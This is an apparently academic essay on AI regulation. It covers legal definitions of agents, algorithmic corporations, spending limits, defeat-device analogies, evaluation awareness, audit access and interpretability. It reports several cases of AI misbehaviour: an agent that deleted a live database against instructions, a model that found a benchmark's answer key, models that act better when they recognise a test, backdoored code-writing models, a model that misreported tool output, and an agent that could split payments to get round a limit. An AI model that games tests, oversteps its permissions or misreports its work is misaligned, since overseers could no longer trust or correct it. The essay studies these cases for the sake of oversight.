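The advice about permissions is good, and it doesn't depend on the claim about reasoning. Someone who thinks agents reason well has even more cause to restrict their access to bank accounts. The proposal also fits partly under behaviour-based rules, because permissions determine what a system can do.

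Osmond and Jego do not show that words like "reason" have misdirected regulators in the way they fear. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, described agents as "mimicking some types of reasoning", but it also warned about giving them access to more personal data than they need, which is a concern about permissions. A better example of a harmful definition is the European Data Protection Supervisor's, which reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. A rule built on it could miss a single agent with access to a company's accounts, but that mistake concerns how systems are built rather than whether they think. Osmond and Jego's own definition of an agent also includes "planning", which suggests that such words are hard to avoid.

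They also count prompt instructions among the things that strictly limit an agent. Yet they criticise another proposal, for agents that check their own actions against a treaty, as "merely advanced prompt engineering" because a model might not comply. That criticism is right, and it applies equally to the prompt instructions on their own list. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, which it could not have done if its permission to delete had been removed.

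Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, show that officials can describe an agent's behaviour without attributing a human mind to it. They grade agents by autonomy, effect on the world, complexity of goals and range of tasks. Osmond and Jego object to grading autonomy on the grounds that adding the loop changes the kind of system. But a loop can run for two steps or two thousand before anyone checks it, and a regulator has good reason to treat those cases differently.

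### A company run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with a hypothetical case set in 2030. Someone asks an AI assistant to fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models, which bring in still more. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the connection.

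Arbel and colleagues argue that the law would need to trace each action to a human who may be responsible, which they call *thin identity*. They also want the law to sort AI systems into lasting units with their own consistent goals, so that it can reward or penalise those units directly. They call this *thick identity*. They compare an AI system to a shop employee who commits a crime. Suing the employer may be right, but the employer can't watch everyone all the time, so the law also needs a way to deter the employee.

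Deterrence works only if the penalty reaches the right target. If Betty misbehaves and her twin Anna always gets the punishment, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna. Copies of an AI model raise the same problem, since nobody knows whether one copy will change its behaviour to avoid a penalty that falls on another.

Arbel and colleagues call their approach "behaviorist". They count something as an agent if it acts as though it is pursuing goals and adjusts when incentives change, and they take no position on whether it is conscious. In a footnote they point out that even bacteria swim towards food and away from poison. But legal penalties only work on an agent that can learn about them and connect them with its goals, which a bacterium can't do. Researchers can test an AI system for that ability whatever they believe about machine reasoning.

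The proposed solution is the *A-corp*, or algorithmic corporation, which could own property, make contracts and be sued. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. This requirement answers the 2018 signatories' objection that a robot has nobody behind it. Every action would carry a digital signature. An AI manager would hold the main key and could give other AI systems *tokens*, which are limited digital permissions. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check the signature, and investigators could later trace the permissions to the owner.

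Arbel and colleagues expect the goals within an A-corp to become consistent over time. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any task, so the managers would avoid sharing control with systems that might waste these resources, and badly run A-corps would go broke. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, but the signatures and the register of owners would be useful even if it proved wrong.

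### One unauthorised purchase

Suppose Maria, who owns a café, tells an AI agent to replace her broken coffee grinder and not to spend more than $100 without asking. She gives it the café's payment card, which has a $5,000 limit. The agent finds no grinder under $100, so it buys a $1,900 espresso machine with a built-in grinder, and the seller refuses to take it back.

Under current American law, Maria probably has to pay. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" make binding contracts even if no human reviewed the terms. The Act treats the program as a tool of the person using it. Maria might recover the money from the developer, for example if it had promised a spending limit that didn't work. In California, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted alone, but it could argue that Maria was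 careless with the card.

Osmond and Jego would ask where the $100 limit was. If it was only a sentence in the prompt, nothing in the code stopped the payment. Maria is then to blame if the software offered a spending limit that she left switched off, and the developer is to blame if it offered none. A regulator could require every payment tool to enforce a limit in code, and nobody would have to find out why the agent chose an espresso machine.

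In Arbel and colleagues' system, Maria would own an A-corp and put, say, $3,000 into it. The purchasing agent would hold a token for up to $100, a figure from one of their examples. The seller's computer would check the token and reject a $1,900 order. Although the papers disagree about what an agent is, both lead to a spending limit that the agent can't override.

The disagreement matters if the agent instead pays in 19 instalments of $100. Each payment is within the limit, so the code and the token both allow it. Osmond and Jego could fairly reply that the developer should have capped the total as well. But a developer is more likely to think of this beforehand if they expect the agent to keep pursuing its goal when something blocks it. Describing the agent as wanting something helps here because it predicts a failure that a list of permissions does not reveal. The developer can then test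 for that failure by giving the agent a hundred tasks that it can't complete within its budget.

Maria's A-corp could not disown the instalments, because the law would treat anything done with its credentials as its own act. The A-corp would pay the $1,900, and Maria's savings would be safe. If the A-corp had held only $500 and bought on credit, the seller could have lost the other $1,400. A court might make Maria pay if she had deliberately left the A-corp short of money, but few sellers would sue over $1,400.

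The loss would also leave the AI manager with less money for its other tasks, which is supposed to make it more careful next time. Arbel and colleagues have published an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. This is useful evidence, but a penalty stated in a simulation is easier to respond to than one an agent must remember through weeks of ordering coffee beans. Until someone tests agents under those conditions, the spending limit is safer protection than the incentive.

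### Personhood and human responsibility

On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) reports that he also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight.

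The warning resembles the 2018 signatories' argument about who should pay, and both hold however intelligent the machine is. Experience with companies gives the warning some support. Business owners have long used chains of companies to hide assets or keep them from creditors, and an A-corp would be much easier to create than a conventional firm with human staff. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they invested. They argue that making owners pay more would not deter harm they could not have prevented, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps.

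That argument leaves out the victim, who needs compensation whether or not the owner could have prevented the harm. Owners also decide how much to let an agent do. If they keep all the profit from a risky agent but can lose only a small stake, they have a reason to put other people at risk.

But responsibility can also be unclear without personhood. In the story about the FBI, no AI system has any legal status, and nobody can work out whose system approved the connection. A public register of owners and a signature on every action would make the people behind the systems easier to find. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would do this without creating a new kind of legal person. Each AI system would be a legal *object* tied to an identified person or company, much as a car is tied to its registered keeper.

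Whether an A-corp would obscure responsibility therefore depends mostly on its liability rules. The Pope's concern would be justified if a victim could sue only the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues would keep victims' claims against careless owners and developers, so the A-corp would be an additional defendant. They are also willing to make owners fully liable if experience shows that limited liability is too generous. A legislature could also require every A-corp to carry insurance, as the European Parliament suggested for robots in 2017.

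## Arguments for judging AI by its behaviour and for looking inside it

A spending limit on an AI agent protects its owner however the agent works internally. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Stanford legal scholars Casey and Lemley (2020) advise lawmakers to write most rules for robots and AI this way. They say lawmakers should "regulate verbs, not nouns", which means restricting conduct instead of defining machines. They doubt that anyone will find the right definition of a robot, because the technology is too varied and changes too fast. They warn that California's law on social media bots defines the term so broadly that owning a smartphone might make someone a bot.

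Kominers (2019), in *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke*, gives an example of a law that avoids the problem. Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act in 2016 to stop ticket touts from using software to buy up concert seats. The Act restricts getting around the controls on ticket websites, such as puzzles meant to keep software out, rather than trying to define a touting bot, so a person who gets around them by hand breaks the same rule.

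Casey and Lemley accept that some laws have to tell robots from people. They would let courts do this case by case and leave any unavoidable definitions to regulators, who can revise them faster than a legislature. The drawback is that a company may not know before launch whether a law covers its product.

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) also advises against basing laws on the term "AI". Schuett derives six requirements for a legal definition, mostly from EU and American law, and applies them to definitions based on a system's technique, use and capabilities. The paper was later revised to discuss the EU's 2021 draft AI Act.

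| Does the definition... | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave out harmless systems? | No | Yes | No |
| include all the dangerous ones? | No | No | No |
| draw a precise line? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| make sense to non-experts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| take little effort to apply? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| survive technical change? | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett calls the ratings subjective, and those for technique look too high, because it is not easy to tell which technique a system uses. Banks and regulators, for example, are still arguing about logistic regression. Schuett contrasts "a simple statistical approach" with supervised learning, but a lender's regression learns from labelled examples, so it meets the paper's definition of supervised learning.

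No single way of defining which AI systems a rule covers passes every test, so Schuett recommends combining them, for example in a rule for police facial recognition systems trained by supervised learning. This rule depends on how a system was built as well as what it does. Naming the technique excludes some systems that lawmakers don't want to cover, but a police force could avoid the rule by buying software trained in another way, which might misidentify just as many people.

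### How well the premises hold up

Critics of defining AI by technique claim that such definitions become outdated quickly, cover harmless software, miss dangerous systems and give companies a reason to redesign their products. Experience can test all of these claims, although deciding what counts as harmless or dangerous also requires a judgement about which risks deserve a law.

The evidence that such definitions go out of date quickly is mixed. Kominers suggests that a definition of AI from ten years earlier would probably have missed neural networks, and Poretschkin cites critics who doubted that the EU could update its list of techniques fast enough. But the list in the 2021 draft included machine learning, so it would have covered every major chatbot released since. The draft's list of *uses* held up less well because it had no place for a model without a particular use, and lawmakers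 had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. Compute thresholds are a better example of a mechanism-based rule that goes out of date, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a given ability requires.

It is harder to show that a legal definition does much harm than to show that its wording covers harmless things. Casey and Lemley's best-known example is that many refrigerators count as "federal interest computers" under an American cybersecurity law from the 1980s. Kominers cites this example to show how overbroad laws can stifle innovation. But the law punishes people who break into computers, so the definition burdens someone who hacks a refrigerator, not the company that makes it.

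The claim that definitions by technique miss dangerous systems has better support. Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm using little more than averaging, which no plausible list of AI techniques would include. Rules about behaviour can also miss incidents. California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident by harm and deception rather than technique, yet it did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

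The AI Act's main duties have not yet started, and nobody has counted the companies that have changed their software to escape the Act. Evidence from other industries suggests that some companies will. Japan's fuel economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and in 2018 the economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made about one car in ten heavier in response. Officials wanted to save fuel, but they had tied the target to weight, which manufacturers could change. Changing how a lender builds its scorecard may be cheaper than making a car heavier.

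A behaviour-based rule creates a similar temptation, because a company can design its product to behave well in the test.

### Volkswagen's test mode

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests using signals such as speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns while the car's driven wheels run on rollers in the laboratory. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

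A different behavioural test exposed the problem. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Their 2014 report showed far higher emissions than in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its next models. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the engine software. They found that it compared the distance a car had driven since starting with the pattern of the official tests, which showed that the high emissions on the road were not caused by a fault.

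American law already banned the mechanism, which it calls a *defeat device*. A defeat device senses something such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. The law allows exceptions, for example to protect an engine from damage. When applying for approval, manufacturers must disclose any design feature that adjusts the controls in this way.

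The ban therefore concerns a mechanism but identifies it by its effect. Every modern engine senses its own speed, and this is illegal only when the car uses that information to pollute more outside the test. Some cars in Europe cleaned their exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was a defeat device, which a manufacturer could not justify under the exception for engine protection if it operated for most of the year. Europe had also added road tests for new models in 2017, so it relied on a better behavioural test as well as the ban.

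### Models that notice a test

Language models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. For a pair with one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American companies did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports similar recognition among 37 open models.

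The figures show what models can recognise when asked, but not that they consider it unprompted. The public records that Li and colleagues used may also differ from a company's real traffic.

Recognising a test matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from AI companies that it can change behaviour. While answering difficult research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that the questions came from a test, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. OpenAI and the research group Apollo trained models to take fewer covert actions. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert actions rose again, so part of the improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

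*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work with weaker results, in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In other experiments, the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave *worse* in a test because it expects its actions in a simulation to have no consequences.

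*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. That is some reassurance, but it is poor evidence that the models did not recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal in six open models that distinguished test questions from ordinary ones. The signal barely matched what the models wrote, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report a similar gap at Anthropic, whose researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

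Suppose a law allows companies to sell a model only if it deceives users in less than 10% of tasks of a certain kind. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model misbehaves in 5% of tests but 25% of the time in ordinary use, because it misbehaves less when it recognises a test. It would therefore break the limit that it appeared to meet. Repeating the test won't reveal the difference. Averaging the rates from both settings won't either, because a model that misbehaves half the time everywhere has the same average as one that always misbehaves in ordinary use and never in tests.

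An auditor has to measure a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest repeating test tasks in conditions that resemble ordinary use, then removing possible signs of a test one at a time to find which ones change the model's behaviour. Some dangerous tasks have no realistic version, and for these they would have the auditor report that the test supports no conclusion about ordinary use. They do not claim that models are aware "in any philosophically loaded sense", and a difference in behaviour between the two settings makes the test result misleading whatever causes it.

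A defeat-device rule for AI could follow the same approach. It could ban safeguards that work less well in ordinary use than under test, and require developers to disclose any difference they find. It should not ban models from detecting tests, since a model that is good at using context can hardly avoid doing so, just as an engine can hardly avoid sensing its speed. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch deliberately, but a model may acquire one in training without anyone intending it. A rule that required proof of intent would miss switches that arose this way.

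### What auditors would need to see

A model could fail in situations that nobody tested, even if it never noticed that it was being tested. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A tester who always gave the year as 2023 could miss it, however many tests they ran.

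Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) generalise the point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Auditors with *black-box* access can only ask a system questions and read its answers. They can find failures this way, but they cannot prove that there are none, however many questions they ask. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access.

*White-box* access lets auditors examine and alter the model's internal numbers. They can use those numbers to calculate which inputs are most likely to make it fail, instead of guessing. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying knowledge, which auditors can expose by retraining the model slightly. A black-box auditor might mistake a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon for an inability to do so.

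*Outside-the-box* access covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's test results. It lets an auditor trace a fault to someone's decision, which a negligence case usually requires. Researchers who examined widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had overlooked.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses on a company's servers without copying anything, or work on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. A company's own staff may be a greater leak risk, since rivals regularly recruit them.

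*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the law should require at least black-box access. Black-box audits work on any kind of system, and their results are supposedly "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it behaves. The research on test recognition has undermined that guarantee, but the other advantages remain. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that an audit that depends on a company's internal tools also depends on its cooperation. They therefore put behaviour first and treat internal evidence as a supplement.

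That is sensible for an auditor whom the company can turn away. A regulator with the power to demand access, as the European Commission now has for general-purpose models, has less reason to accept the limit. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking performance than reading source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument is reasonable for source code, because the few thousand lines that run a neural network reveal little about what it has learned, but it does not extend to the trained model or its data.

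### What interpretability can show a regulator

Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the activity inside a neural network represents. Their methods can already help explain particular incidents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model in February 2026, describes a case in which Claude misreported the output of a software tool, giving instead a different answer it had already worked out. Just after it wrote the false figure, internal patterns that the researchers associate with deception became active. They concluded that attention to the earlier answer had caused the substitution, and that the model then represented its own report as misleading.

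An investigator applying SB 53 would want evidence like this, because the law distinguishes a model that deceives its developer from one that makes a mistake. Here there is evidence of both, since the false figure began as something like an error and the signs of deception came afterwards.

Anthropic also investigated why Claude had refused to help make safety tests harder to recognise. Claude wrote that the work would undermine the tests. This explanation made so little sense that the researchers suspected it was a cover story, but they found no internal signs of concealment beyond those the request itself had triggered. This supports the view that Claude "meant" its explanation, but only if the researchers' tools would have detected any concealment.

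That condition limits most uses of interpretability by a regulator. A breathalyser reading is good evidence because scientists have compared such readings with blood tests from many drivers. Nobody has done the equivalent for a pattern that researchers label "deception". One of Anthropic's tools, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's activity in words, and it can be wrong. Heidari and colleagues' detector for test recognition worked well in some layers of a network but did worse than chance in others. A regulator could not certify that a model is free of a problem just because such a tool failed to detect it.

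Researchers can alter a model's internal activity as well as observe it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Tim Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If the method works on models that weren't trained to have this flaw, a regulator could run a test twice, once with the recognition suppressed, and compare the results. Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model sometimes misbehaved more. But the adjustment might also affect something other than test recognition, so the result with recognition suppressed does not necessarily show how the model behaves with real users.

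Interpretability is therefore most useful for helping regulators decide what to examine and for checking a company's account of an incident. For now, the evidence comes almost entirely from the companies. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on interpretability to argue that the model had no dangerous goals of its own. The outside review by METR (2026) helps, but Anthropic had built the model, chosen the methods and run most of the tests. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports evidence from inside the model that it represents some reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this finding, which could also help a plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company.

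### Does calling AI imitation breed complacency?

Some people fear that lawmakers who think of AI as a parrot or an autocomplete will regulate it too lightly. The investor Marc Andreessen used this kind of reasoning in a June 2023 essay that urged governments to let companies build AI as fast as they could. He wrote that a machine "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He may be right, but AI can do harm without being alive, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

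Legislators who opposed a particular rule for this reason are harder to find. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the chief dangers would not come from evil robots with red lasers for eyes. He accepted that AI poses dangers but ranked others above that one. Some of the best-known sceptics want stricter rules. When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues on the stochastic parrot paper rejected its talk of powerful digital minds and asked for regulation requiring companies to disclose how they build their systems.

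Surveys offer a little support. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The first group thought safety research was less important. But a person can regard AI as a tool and still believe it reasons, and a survey cannot show which opinion came first. In a much larger survey that the Pew Research Center published the same year, more than half of both American adults and AI experts worried that the government would regulate AI too little, but Pew did not ask whether they thought AI reasons.

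To test the complacency claim properly, researchers would describe the same system, with the same record of successes and failures, as reasoning to some lawmakers and as imitating to others, then ask each group how strictly they would regulate it. Without such a test, there is little direct evidence for the claim.

The G7 group of rich democracies has warned about AI models that replicate themselves. Osmond and Jego object that this treats a model like a virus, when all it can do is write a script that copies files if a badly secured computer runs it. Their description is accurate, but it does not make the copying less likely or less harmful. A regulator who dropped the warning because of its bad metaphor would overlook a real risk.

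### Misplaced trust and blame

Others worry that talk of reasoning makes people trust AI too much and lets companies avoid blame. In 2014 Adam Waytz and colleagues tested parts of this worry by putting 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some a self-driving car, and some an identical self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the humanlike car more than the plain self-driving one, and they blamed the car and its makers less when another driver caused an accident. However, the experiment tested the effect of humanlike features rather than claims about reasoning, and participants were not deciding a lawsuit.

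Wording alone can change how people assign responsibility. In a 2020 study of a picture made with AI, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that people held the human artist less responsible when the software was described as an agent instead of a tool. A company that describes its product as "deciding" things may benefit from a similar shift, though findings about credit for a picture may not apply to damages for an injury.

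In 2025, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming came closest to addressing the dispute about reasoning. They asked 410 people what mental abilities a language model had, then had them answer a set of questions and let them change their answers after seeing the model's advice. People who credited the model with intelligence, including the ability to reason, took its advice much more often. Those who credited it with feelings or other experiences took it, if anything, less often. The study can't show that the belief caused the trust, since people who have had good advice from a chatbot may reasonably conclude that it is intelligent. But it suggests that requiring chatbots to tell users they have no feelings would do little to stop people from relying on bad advice. A warning about how often the advice is wrong would address the belief in the model's intelligence, which is the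 one associated with trust.
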